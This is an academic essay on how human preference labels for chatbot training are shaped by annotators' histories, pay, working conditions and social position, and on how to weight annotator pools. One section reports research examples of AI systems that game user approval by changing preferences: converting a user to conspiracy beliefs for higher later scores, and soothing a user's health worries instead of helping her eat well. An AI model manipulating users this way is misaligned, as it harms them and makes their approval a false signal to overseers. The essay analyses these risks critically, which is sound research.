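A hypothetical annotator spent twelve years cleaning offices for supervisors who spoke to her as if she were a child. She now compares pairs of chatbot answers and marks which is more respectful. In one pair, the user wants to know how to challenge a deduction from their wages. Answer A praises the user for asking such a clever question, explains that payslips are confusing, and suggests leaving it to the manager, who knows best. Answer B lists the checks to make and gives the wording for a short written query, but she marks A as more respectful.

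If the developer treats the label as an accurate judgement of what is respectful, the model learns to patronise people. Users who have never been patronised would be annoyed, and users who have would get more of it, along with worse advice about their wages. The developer's mistake would be to define respect by the annotator's standard, which may be no more than not being shouted at.

Discarding the label could be wrong for other reasons. She may have noticed that B reads like a reprimand, or she may know from experience that cleaners who send written queries lose their shifts. Either way, her choice contains a warning that the designers would have missed. The developer would also need a rule for discarding labels, and one that gives less weight to people with her history would silence them again. Robeyns makes a similar point about large surveys, where researchers can use class, caste or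 gender to find where preferences may have adapted but can't always work out from this how to clean the data.

So the developer should ask her, but she may guess which reply her employer wants. Questions about her past are intrusive, and a leading question could create the opinion it was meant to uncover. If the developer follows up only on the labels it dislikes, the interviews become another way of screening for agreement.

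A less intrusive follow-up would show her a third answer that is as warm as A and as useful as B, and give the same comparison to annotators who had chosen B. If she picks the new answer, she had chosen A because the pair offered nothing better, and the original label is little evidence about condescension. If she still prefers A, the developer has more reason to think she applies an unusual standard, and can ask her to describe what makes an answer respectful. Until then, the label is good evidence of how the two answers struck one person, but weak evidence of which one respects the user.

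### Preferences that AI systems change

An AI system can help shape what people want. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite an experiment in which people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. These findings concern attitudes and mood, and people's underlying preferences may not have changed, but the results suggest that a system can affect people in ways their daily use of it doesn't reveal.

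Standard training methods represent a person's preferences with one fixed reward function, which scores each of the AI's actions. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues let the function change over time, including in response to the AI's actions. The system's designer then has to decide which version of the person's reward function to use.

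In the paper's simplest example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially scores each showing at −100. After one showing, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores each further showing at +100. Suppose leaving him alone scores zero and the AI acts three times.

| Who does the scoring | Three showings | Leaving Bob alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 0 |
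| Bob as he is at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 300 | 0 |

An AI that maximises the total of Bob's scores from each moment will convert him, because his later high scores soon outweigh his initial low ones. Carroll and colleagues say that recommender systems trained on clicks come closest to this. An AI scored on Bob's final opinion has even more reason to convert him, and a single showing is then enough to raise its score. Carroll and colleagues liken RLHF to final scoring, because annotators judge an answer after it has affected them.

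The comparison applies only loosely to paid annotators. Flattery or false confidence in one answer to a stranger's question may sway an annotator's verdict, but it will rarely change what they want in life. The comparison fits better when a company trains on ratings from people who have used a chatbot for months. In another of the paper's examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly but sincerely approves of the assistant.

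A user's approval does not vindicate an assistant that helped to produce the standard by which she judges it. Any system could pass that test by changing people thoroughly enough, so more complete manipulation would be easier to defend. The same reasoning would excuse deprivation. If a fox stopped wanting grapes because someone had fenced them off, that person could cite the fox's contentment as a defence.

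A preference may still count after an AI has changed it. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. Suppose Bob had dreaded violin lessons and come to love them. His scores could match the ones in the table exactly, so the scores can't distinguish a good teacher from a manipulator, but how the change came about can. If Bob learned that the system had shown him conspiracy theories because believers are easier to please, he would have a reason to doubt his new beliefs. A violinist who learns that her teacher chose easy pieces to keep her interested has no such reason to doubt her love of the violin.

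Having an AI follow people's original preferences isn't safe either. Carroll and colleagues describe a user who begins with unhealthy patterns of thought. A therapy chatbot that followed his original preferences would keep encouraging those patterns. Another of their characters, Derek, longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

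The paper compares eight objectives and finds that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be much use. One of the most cautious permits influence only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as what would happen if the AI did nothing. This protects Bob from the conspiracy theories, but it would also rule out the violin lessons, because the Bob who dreads them would rather the AI did nothing. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, since people help one another acceptably without a theory of which self to serve.

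Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence what people want and propose limits on that influence. Their approach, constructive alignment, aims at people's well-being over time, subject to five constraints. The system should not set people's immediate wants against their deeper values. People should endorse the outcome when they look back on it. The system should not make them more mistaken about facts that their preferences depend on, and it should keep their options open when its estimate of what they want is uncertain. Finally, designers would estimate at each step how far a person's preferences have moved from where they would have been under some baseline, such as no AI or a human tutor, and would cap both the total shift and the shift in any single step.

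Looking back with approval is the weakest of these safeguards on its own, because Bob and Alice would both approve. The limits on false belief and on the amount of change do more to protect them. But the proposal leaves open how to measure a preference, which baseline to use and where to set the caps, and Kanwal and Tran say that each choice involves a value judgment.

They also concede that a baseline of no intervention fails when people's existing preferences already reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. A tight cap would stop an assistant from talking Alice out of looking after her health, but also from helping the former cleaner to expect better treatment, if that meant a large or rapid change in what she was willing to accept.

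## How annotators' working conditions and social position affect their labels

The former cleaner's standard of respect came from an earlier job. Annotation is also a job, and its pay, deadlines and supervisors could change what she clicks even if nothing in her past did. That would be a problem for the argument that labels have authority, which assumes in its third premise that an annotator's position does not distort the preference they record.

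Suppose the owner of a small firm asks a chatbot to polish a job advertisement for a secretary who is a "native English speaker". Answer A corrects the grammar and praises the result. Answer B makes the same corrections, then warns that the phrase excludes fluent speakers who learned English later and suggests "fluent English" instead. An annotator who learned English at fifteen thinks B is clearly better.

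Inequality can keep a person's view from reaching the model at three stages. A company may not hire her as an annotator. If it does, a time limit or a rule about pay may lead her to choose response A even though she prefers response B. If she chooses B, the company may treat her label as a mistake because most other annotators chose A.

### Who gets the work

Anthropic recruited its 2022 annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where clients posted small tasks for approved workers. Kauffman (2026), who used to work there full-time, reports in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that more than 500,000 people once signed up. Amazon gave workers about a month's notice in late August 2026 and closed the site on 30 September.

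AI companies have begun paying experts very well. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering civil rights lawyers $400 an hour in October. Pay varies widely even within a field. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed typical rates for law, medicine and finance from $24 an hour at one platform to $300 at another. These advertised rates don't show how many hours of work anyone gets. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes even the best-paid annotators as expendable.

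Credentials also matter for general work. Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, a job listing at $50 to $60 an hour, asks for master's study or a degree from a "prestigious institution" plus two to three years' experience. Applicants also need a recent Apple computer, which may have a technical reason but still excludes people who can't afford one. According to Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association*, many jobs in Kenya require a degree, a fast internet connection and a good computer, and then pay a few cents per task. Requirements like these could easily leave few annotators who have ever been excluded by the phrase "native English speaker".

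Three recent surveys describe the lower-paid part of the workforce. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (September 2025) covers the United States. Its publishers are AWU-CWA, a Communications Workers of America union for workers at Google's parent company, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports on a survey in Kenya with the Data Labelers Association, a workers' group with about 1,100 members. *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) studied people who take small tasks through online platforms.

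| Survey | Respondents | How the researchers reached them | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWU-CWA and TechEquity, United States | 160, of whom 15 also gave interviews | Social media and workers' networks | Median of $15 an hour |
| WageIndicator, Kenya | 57 | The association's own channels | About 26,100 shillings (roughly $200) a month for men and 21,850 for women, from their main source of data work |
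| Raymond and colleagues, Egypt | 639 complete responses | Tasks posted on two platforms | Average of $58.76 a month, or about $1.22 an hour |

A lawyer paid $400 an hour would earn in about nine minutes what the average Egyptian respondent earned in a month. But pay that is low by American standards is not always low locally. The Egyptian respondents' hourly pay was slightly above the national average of $1.01, and their monthly income was low partly because they spent only about 12 hours a week on the platforms. In Kenya, most respondents earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, but only two in ten men, and no women, earned enough to cover WageIndicator's estimate of the costs of living and working.

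None of the three surveys used a random sample. TechEquity and AWU-CWA told people that the results of their American questionnaire, the *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, would support organisations "working to build worker power", which probably attracted people with grievances. The Kenyan survey took place during mass layoffs, after Meta ended its contract with a large Nairobi firm. The Egyptian sample is larger and less open to this objection, but it includes people whose tasks were to like posts or watch videos. None of the surveys reports separately on people who compare chatbots' answers.

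In the Data Workers' Inquiry, 19 data workers in Venezuela, Kenya, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany investigated their own workplaces with their colleagues and published the results as reports, films and comics. Their testimony can establish that a practice exists, such as Amazon paying some Mechanical Turk workers in gift cards, but not how common it is.

### How the job could change a click

Sixty-nine per cent of the American respondents had to meet an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those said the estimates were often too short for accurate work. One described having five minutes to read, grade and comment on an essay-length text. Reading two 1,000-word answers takes more than eight minutes at a typical speed of 240 words a minute. An annotator in a hurry might compare only the opening paragraphs and the formatting. In the job-advertisement case, the two answers make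 the same corrections and the warning comes at the end of B, so she could miss the only difference that matters.

Some workers said they lose money if they take longer. A worker at the contractor Telus described being paid for only five minutes to check a video that might last three hours, so checking it carefully would mean working unpaid.

Workers also often don't know how their employer judges them. Only 14 per cent of the American respondents called the requirements for staying in good standing completely clear, and 31 per cent said their employer had suspended them, usually without pay. On Mechanical Turk, clients could refuse to pay for finished work without any consequences, according to In These Times' *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*. A worker who can't tell what will get a label rejected has a reason to choose the one they think most other people would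 choose, since that is usually the safest.

Suppose a company pays 50 cents for a label only if it matches the majority choice of three other annotators, each of whom has a 70 per cent chance of choosing A. The majority will choose A 78.4 per cent of the time, since 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. An annotator then earns 39 cents on average by choosing A and 11 cents by choosing B.

Suppose that 100 annotators work under this rule. 70 prefer A and 30 prefer B, but half of the 30 click A to be safe. A's total rises from 70 to 85, and the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula roughly doubles, from 0.85 to 1.73. Two annotators picked at random would now agree about 74 per cent of the time instead of 58 per cent. A company that judged quality by agreement would conclude that its data had improved, even though it had lost half of the dissenting preferences. This example shows how the rule could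 distort labels, but it is unclear how many employers reject labels for disagreeing with the majority.

The client's instructions can change a label without any pressure, since an annotator told to put the user's request first may sensibly choose A. They can also affect whether annotators judge things they don't understand. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that Google used to encourage its raters to skip specialised answers if they lacked the expertise, but in late 2024 began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood.

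### What researchers have measured

The evidence is strongest for the effect of instructions on labels. Milagros Miceli and colleagues spent several weeks at two image-annotation companies, in Argentina and Bulgaria, for *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020). They found that annotators mostly applied categories that clients and managers had set, and that almost everyone treated this as normal. Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues, in *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, mention a fear of the "tyranny of the crowd worker", in which annotators, or the people who write their guidelines, set the norms for everyone else. Miceli's fieldwork suggests that the people who write the guidelines have most of this power. But she and her colleagues studied how people worked, mostly on images, and did not measure how much different instructions would have changed the labels.

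Experiments have shown that training and task design can change people's labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed people's comparisons by training them in a different standard of judgment. In a 2019 study of hate-speech data, Maarten Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether tweets were offensive. Workers who saw a one-line note that a tweet was probably in African American English were less likely to call it offensive than workers who saw only the tweet. A client would normally decide whether to include such a note.

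Evidence about pay is less clear. In a 2009 experiment on Mechanical Turk, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found that people who earned more per task did more tasks but did not do them better. This suggests that higher rates alone won't make labels more accurate. But the tasks were puzzles with right answers, and the workers were not risking their livelihoods, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether insecurity makes people hide unusual opinions.

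The evidence on time pressure, suspensions and fear comes mainly from workers' reports. Workers are well placed to know that they rushed, but they can't easily tell how often these pressures changed their labels. To find out, a developer could randomly assign annotators to two contracts with the same hourly rate, one with guaranteed hours and no rejections for disagreement, and the other with the usual terms. If the secure group chose B more often in cases like the job advertisement, the usual terms had been suppressing a real preference. This kind of distortion is plausible, especially for minority views, but nobody will know its size until someone runs such a test.

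Bad conditions can wrong workers even if they don't affect the labels. Two-thirds of the American respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30 per cent said they were paid for such time. Someone who works 29 paid hours at $15 an hour and waits another eight unpaid earns $435 for 37 hours, or $11.76 an hour. If campaigners argue only that better conditions would improve AI, a company that found cheap labels to be just as accurate could reject their whole case.

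Good pay doesn't make annotators' labels authoritative either. According to Mercor's listing, projects can end early "depending on needs and performance", so a client could still drop a well-paid annotator over an unwelcome label.

### Whose judgment people believe

An annotator can have fair pay, enough time and the courage to report her real preference, and still be treated unfairly when someone reviews her work. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker argues that people can wrong others specifically as knowers. In testimonial injustice, a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice. Fricker's example is the jury in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, which disbelieves Tom Robinson because he is Black. In hermeneutical injustice, a society lacks the concepts that a group needs to make sense of its own experience. Before the term "sexual harassment" existed,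 Carmita Wood, an American office worker, left her job because of a professor's advances and then could not explain why to the unemployment office.

The first idea fits annotation only in part. A former worker at the platform Outlier told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that someone without business expertise had marked down their answer in their own field. Managers preferred workers to raise their average by doing more tasks rather than appeal. This was a failure to listen to someone who knew more, but it may have come from haste rather than prejudice. An automatic rule that rejects minority labels doesn't take the annotator's identity into account, so it isn't prejudiced in Fricker's sense, though it will repeatedly penalise people whose experience is rare in the pool. The concept fits better if a client trusts labels from Cairo less than labels from California without checking either. Raymond and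 colleagues found that some Egyptian workers believed their nationality lowered their pay and their chances of getting tasks, but the researchers did not test whether it did.

Hermeneutical injustice has a loose parallel in the design of the task. Our annotator knows exactly what is wrong with "native English speaker", but she can't explain it on a form that only lets her choose A or B. The parallel is loose because Fricker means concepts that a whole society lacks and that take years to develop, while a company can add a text box to the form in an afternoon.

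Ignoring someone's label loses knowledge only if they knew something the majority didn't. The majority may be right about the advertisement, and the minority label may be a mistake. So a developer needs to know when a person's social position makes their judgment more reliable.

### What standpoint theory claims

Standpoint theory is an attempt to answer this. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, divide it into three claims:

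- **Situated knowledge.** What people are in a position to know depends on their history and social situation, which affect both the evidence they meet and the concepts they have for interpreting it.
- **Achievement.** People do not get a standpoint automatically by belonging to a group. They develop it with others, by reflecting critically on a form of oppression and resisting it.
- **Epistemic advantage.** People who have achieved such a standpoint often know more about certain subjects than people who haven't.

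The first claim is hard to deny, because someone employers have rejected for her accent has evidence about hiring that a native speaker may lack. The achievement claim explains why this experience may not be enough. After several rejections, our annotator might have concluded that her English was poor. She might have realised only after talking to others with the same experience that employers were using "native" to exclude people who spoke English perfectly well. A native speaker who joined those conversations could learn this too, and Fazelpour and Fleisher accept that outsiders can achieve a standpoint.

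Standpoint theory is easier to reconcile with the evidence on adaptive preferences if insight takes reflection as well as experience. After twelve years under condescending supervisors, a cleaner might notice the slightest disrespect, or might accept anything short of shouting. The second outcome would be puzzling if experience alone conferred insight, but both are to be expected if reflection is needed too. A developer that hires former cleaners therefore can't assume which outcome it will get.

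For that reason, Fazelpour and Fleisher warn developers against using demographic categories as a substitute for standpoints. A company could recruit more people from a marginalised group, learn little about the harm it wanted to understand, and wrongly believe it had consulted the right people. They suggest working with community leaders, civil society organisations and advocacy groups, who are more likely to have thought about the issue together.

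Someone then has to decide which groups have really understood their situation, and the obvious test is whether they reach the conclusions one expects. A company that chose its advocacy groups this way would be screening for agreement again. Advocates may also hold stronger views than the people they speak for. Naming the subject before choosing the advisers, and inviting groups that disagree with one another, would reduce the risk but not remove it.

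The claim of advantage is also limited to certain questions. Fazelpour and Fleisher give the example of a Black woman in the United States who, with the relevant standpoint, is better at recognising subtle slights, or at seeing how an apparently flattering phrase such as "Strong Black Woman" can be a harmful stereotype. It does not follow that she is better at judging whether a chatbot's arithmetic is right. They also think that differences in background matter little in routine tasks. For technical questions, the relevant experience may have nothing to do with oppression. In another of their examples, an evaluator notices a privacy risk that everyone else misses, because she knows of other datasets an attacker could combine with the AI's output.

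A developer can use this without accepting the whole theory. Fazelpour and Fleisher note that feminist empiricists explain much of the same pattern just by pointing out that people in different positions have different evidence. That is enough reason to take our annotator's label seriously on a question about hiring.

Knowing how a phrase affects job-seekers doesn't give an annotator the authority to settle whether a chatbot should volunteer advice to someone who only asked for help with grammar. Standpoint theory also counts against giving every label equal weight, since it implies that some people's judgments on some subjects deserve more. In Coyne's terms, it supports choosing annotators for their relevant knowledge and using their labels as evidence about a fact.

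### Asking annotators to explain where they stand

If reflection matters as much as social position, developers could build some reflection into the task. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Label from Somewhere* with 30 workers from the research platform Prolific, who earned £9 an hour and took 32 minutes on average. The researchers adjusted recruitment to get a mix of genders, ethnicities and abilities, and 17 participants were white and 10 were Black.

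Arzberger and colleagues studied a process they call reflexive annotating. Participants first described their ethnicity, gender and ability, and noted how each had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretary and one for a beauty product. Finally, they highlighted the passages that seemed fair or unfair, tagged each one with the parts of their identity that had influenced them, and briefly explained why. The researchers looked for patterns in the written answers and interviewed five participants for about an hour each.

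People drew on different parts of their identity for different texts. One Black woman tagged her gender when she criticised the job advertisement and her ethnicity when she criticised the beauty advertisement. A developer who had recorded only her age, sex and race would not have known which of them mattered for each text. Others reasoned from sympathy, such as a man who had never experienced discrimination in hiring but said he could easily imagine being upset by it.

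Reflection also changed at least one person's opinion. A Black woman rated the job advertisement "very fair", but on rereading noticed that its requirement for native English speakers could exclude bilingual people who speak English perfectly. A developer who saw only her original rating would have seen no reason for concern.

The beauty advertisement, which promised "the flawless fairness you truly deserve", is a useful test of whether social position alone gives people insight. The woman who had tagged her ethnicity thought the text treated darker skin as inferior. Another Black woman said the line made her feel good, because she was unhappy with her skin. The two women shared a race and gender but judged the line differently, as we would expect if the achievement thesis were true. Their disagreement doesn't confirm the thesis, since nobody recorded whether the first woman had ever discussed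 the subject with others or campaigned on it. It would also be presumptuous to conclude that the second woman had missed something, because she was describing how the line made her feel and is the best judge of that.

The study can't show that reflection makes labels better, because it had no comparison group who rated the texts without first describing their identities. The researchers had also deliberately filled both texts with cues about fairness. Asking people how their identity shaped a judgment assumes that it did. Some participants may have supplied a connection because the task required one, and Arzberger and colleagues acknowledge that some engagement was "performative". The participants also wrote their explanations after giving their ratings, and Wu's experiment with swapped answers showed that people readily defend choices they never made.

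Reflection was also hard on some workers. One found it emotional to remember how he had tried to fit in as a child, and a white woman felt guilty thinking about her advantages. Another was uncomfortable sharing intimate information until she learned that Prolific would not pass it on. Some participants wrote almost nothing, and one man's whole explanation was the word "Women". Arzberger and colleagues interpret such replies as a decision to hold back, which is possible, but people paid by the task may also just have wanted to finish.

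These burdens would probably be greater in ordinary annotation work. Participants in a university study had the protection of an ethics committee and little to lose. A rater who fears suspension has good reason not to tell an employer about a disability. Details that seem harmless separately can also identify someone when combined. Arzberger and colleagues suggest using the method selectively, for high-stakes or morally complex cases.

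A developer could get some of the benefit without asking about anyone's identity. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend collecting the reasons for each judgment along with the judgment. If our annotator writes that "native English speaker" excludes some fluent speakers, anyone can check the point without knowing where she grew up, even though her background may explain why she noticed it. This won't work for every judgment. If she writes that an answer is humiliating to read, the developer can ask other people whether they feel the same, but can't check whether she does.

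## Whether a representative pool of annotators can speak for everyone

A woman suspects that her 74-year-old father is sending money to a scammer and asks a chatbot how to monitor his spending. The chatbot explains how to use his password to log into his bank account without telling him. The company that makes the chatbot then asks annotators whether the answer is harmful.

Even if the company pays its annotators well, gives them plenty of time and listens to their reasons, it hears from a few thousand people at most, while the model may give similar advice to millions. The fourth premise of the argument for the authority of labels is that those few thousand can stand in for everyone the advice affects. The usual way to try to make this true is to recruit a representative pool, meaning one whose make-up matches that of the population it stands for.

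### Representative and diverse pools

A representative pool shows how common each opinion is. A diverse pool, which contains many relevant viewpoints whatever their share of the population, is better for finding the risks and reasons people can see. Suppose one adult in 200 has had a relative steal from their bank account. A representative pool of 1,000 would contain about five such people, and their labels would barely change the overall result. A developer who recruited 100 of them might learn that the thefts often began with a shared password. But if 60 per cent of that pool called a model's answer harmful, the developer couldn't conclude that 60 per cent of the public would.

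Neither kind of pool automatically acts on anyone's behalf. A 70-year-old annotator represents older people statistically if including her brings the pool's answers closer to the population's. A lawyer represents a client in a much stronger sense, because the lawyer must pursue the client's interests and explain their work to the client, who can dismiss them. Older people did not choose the annotator and can't replace her. She probably gave her own opinion without thinking about theirs, as a pollster would want.

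Coyne proposes a "mini-legislature", a group of annotators with authority to decide, which would partly close this gap. But Coyne allows the group to be either random or representative. A lottery gives everyone an equal chance of deciding, which is a fair way to share power even if the people chosen happen to be mostly young. Quotas on a crowdwork site only make the pool resemble the population, and a man who has never heard of the site still has no chance of selection. Answers from similar people may be good evidence of what he thinks, but they don't give him a fair chance to decide.

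### Which population counts

A pool of annotators can only be representative of a particular population. Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, advise developers to define that population before recruiting anyone.

The pool could represent the chatbot's users, since the company built the product for them. But users who ask about an elderly parent's spending are mostly in the daughter's position, and her father may never have used a chatbot. A sample of citizens would include people like both of them, but it would leave out people abroad who use the same model and may have different ideas about privacy within families. Sampling everyone affected sounds fairest, but nobody has a list of those people, and the list would change with every question. Some of them, such as young children, couldn't work as annotators.

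Someone also has to decide how to count the members of the chosen population, and statistics can't settle whether countries or people should count equally. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared the opinions of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel with those of AI models. They didn't weight countries by population, because the largest countries would then have driven the results. That is sensible for a comparison of countries, but an annotator pool built the same way would give a person in a small country far more influence than a person in a large one.

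Outsiders usually can't tell which population a large developer had in mind. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis that found developers of major models virtually stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds after 2022.

### How much groups differ

The make-up of a pool matters only if different people label the same answers differently. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of whether they do, with 1,095 participants recruited through Prolific in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. All the prompts concerned gender. The answers came from a small model without safety training, which the researchers sometimes instructed to reply as an empathetic person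 or as someone who believes in patriarchy.

People who rated the same answer disagreed in 85.3 per cent of cases, but this need not reflect deep conflict. The researchers counted any difference on a five-point scale as disagreement, even between "agree" and "strongly agree", and about three people rated each answer. Suppose three people have exactly the same view, and each gives the rating that fits it best half the time, the one just above a quarter of the time and the one just below a quarter of the time. They would all give the same rating in only 16 per cent of cases and "disagree" in the other 84 per cent.

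Comparisons between groups are more informative. Men found the answers less toxic than women did. Conservatives found them more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants found them more emotionally aware than White participants did. Ali and colleagues describe the men's ratings as 18 per cent less toxic and the Black participants' ratings of emotional awareness as 44 per cent higher, but these are differences in odds. If half of the women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 45 per cent of otherwise similar men would, and if half of the White participants called an answer emotionally aware, about 59 per cent of otherwise similar Black participants would.

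The researchers made 70 such comparisons. Seven were statistically significant at about the 1 per cent level, where chance alone would produce about one, so some of the differences are real. The other comparisons found no significant difference, including those between Germans and Americans on all five qualities. Some groups were too small for the researchers to detect anything but a large difference.

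Ali and colleagues then tuned seven small and medium-sized models on ratings from one group at a time. Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than models tuned on conservatives' ratings, and models tuned on White participants' ratings scored 4.7 points higher than those tuned on Black participants' ratings. Models tuned on women's ratings were 3.4 points less toxic than those tuned on men's.

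This is good evidence that the choice of annotators affects how a model behaves. It doesn't show that liberal or White annotators teach models better, because another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results by its own standard. Conservatives and Black participants had recognised emotional awareness in answers where others had not, and models trained on their labels may have shown it in ways GPT-4o-mini didn't detect. Two human experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 85 per cent of a sample of 50 answers, but this only shows that they largely shared its standard.

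The researchers' decisions changed the models more than the annotators' gender did. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 24.2 points, compared with 15.8 points when the researchers kept only the majority rating for each answer. Even with a perfectly balanced pool of annotators, the developer alone would still decide whether to keep every rating or only the majority's.

### Why categories are weak proxies for views

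Members of the same group also disagreed with one another. Ali and colleagues measured this for toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, and was 0.38 among both women and men. A developer who adds a woman to a pool is therefore adding the view of one person, which may be quite different from the views of other women.

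The group an annotator belongs to is more closely related to their labels on some questions than on others. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), annotators labelled social media posts about US elections. Their ideology was clearly associated with whether they labelled a post as speculation (0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1) but hardly at all with whether they labelled it a conspiracy theory (0.06). *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) examined several datasets and found that age was strongly related to ratings of toxicity, while demographic traits were only weakly related to ratings of chatbot safety.

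*Beyond Demographics* (2025) describes a more direct test, in which researchers trained models to predict ratings by people absent from the training data. Adding those people's demographic traits to the text barely improved the predictions. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which traits such as age, gender, income, politics and education explained only a limited part of the variation among annotators. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) warns researchers who study annotators against the ecological fallacy, the mistake of treating a group's average as a guide to each member's opinion.

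Wightman and colleagues measured how closely people's survey answers matched those of ten AI models, then tried to predict the match from each person's country and 15 social and demographic traits. Together these explained between 28 and 43 per cent of the variation, depending on the model. When the researchers reweighted each country's respondents so that all the countries had a similar mix of traits, the gaps between countries barely shrank. The study used survey answers rather than preference labels, but it suggests that a developer couldn't make a pool of Swedes stand in for Bulgarians by choosing Swedes with a similar mix of ages, incomes and education.

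Balancing a pool of annotators can still be worthwhile, because a trait that predicts individuals' preferences poorly can have a large effect on the total.

### Correcting a skewed pool

In the case of the father's bank account, suppose that half of all adults are under 50, and that 40 per cent of these younger adults call the answer harmful, compared with 70 per cent of older adults. Then 55 per cent of all adults call it harmful. A developer could not predict someone's opinion well from their age.

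Online pools tend to be young. In Ali and colleagues' study, 87 per cent of participants were 50 or younger. If 80 per cent of a pool is under 50, the share who call the answer harmful is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 70 = 46 per cent. The difference in age mix alone changes the majority verdict from harmful to harmless.

Pollsters correct for an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to people from under-represented groups. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to annotation. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the annotator pool.

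| | Under 50 | 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Share of population | 50% | 50% |
| Labels in a pool of 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Weight of each label | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 | 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 |
| Labels calling the answer harmful | 320 | 140 |
| The same labels after weighting | 200 | 350 |

The weighted total is 550 out of 1,000, which gives the correct figure of 55 per cent. But weighting makes the estimate less precise, because the result now depends heavily on 200 people. The standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which here is 1,000² / 1,562.5 = 640. The company has paid for 1,000 labels but has the precision of 640, which raises the margin of error from about 3.1 to 3.9 percentage points.

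Weighting also assumes that the older people in the pool resemble older people in general. They may not, since people who do paid tasks online probably know more about stolen passwords than most older people do. Suppose 70 per cent of the older annotators call the answer harmful but only 50 per cent of all older adults would. The true figure for the population is then 45 per cent. The skewed pool's 46 per cent was close to this only by luck, and weighting raises it to 55 per cent, wrongly suggesting that a majority would call the answer harmful.

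Eckman and colleagues tested their method in a simulation, using 3,000 tweets that many people had already labelled. They invented two equally common types of person, one quicker to take offence than the other, and trained models on labels from pools with too few of the quicker type. The models' yes-or-no classifications stayed about as accurate, but their estimates of how many people would object got worse. Copying the under-represented type's labels fixed those estimates for offensive language. It didn't help overall with hate speech, which annotators had rarely identified, though the estimates showed signs of improving on the closest cases.

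The steady verdicts make sense, because a skewed pool can flip a majority only when opinion is fairly evenly divided. But the simulation couldn't test the assumption most likely to fail, which is that annotators match the people they stand for. The researchers built that assumption in by giving everyone of the same type the same tendencies.

Underrepresentation is hardest to correct when a group has few annotators. Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Preferences?*, asked 1,000 crowdworkers whether a moderator should treat pairs of similar comments about different social groups in the same way. When they combined the results with an earlier dataset, they had only five non-White Republican women aged 38 or over. If a developer gave such a group ten times its normal weight, any careless answers from its members would also count ten times as much.

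Lerner and colleagues tried another remedy, training separate models on labels from broad groups, such as women or Republicans, and letting the models vote with equal weight. The combined vote predicted labels significantly better for nine of 24 combinations of gender, race, age and politics, and significantly worse for none. Averaging several models often improves predictions, so better representation may not fully explain the gain. A model trained on one group's labels did not usually predict that group's labels best, though it should have if each group had a distinctive view to learn. The labels were also people's guesses about what the average American thinks, not their own opinions.

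### Who chooses and who lives with the choice

An unrepresentative pool matters most to the people it leaves out. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) measured this effect with data collected in late 2023 from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries. The pool included British and American samples matched to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. Participants described their values, then talked to some of 21 models about subjects they chose and scored the replies from 1 to 100.

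The researchers then simulated letting a small group pick one model for everybody. They drew a group at random, found the model it rated highest on average, and checked how the rest of the population had rated that model. They repeated this many times with groups of different sizes and kinds.

Larger groups tended to choose models that the American population liked better. Groups made up only of men chose models that the population liked less than those chosen by representative groups of the same size. Groups of 100 White people chose models that the population as a whole liked slightly better than those chosen by representative groups of 100, but that people who were not White liked less. A developer who looked only at the average would have concluded that leaving minorities out had improved the result.

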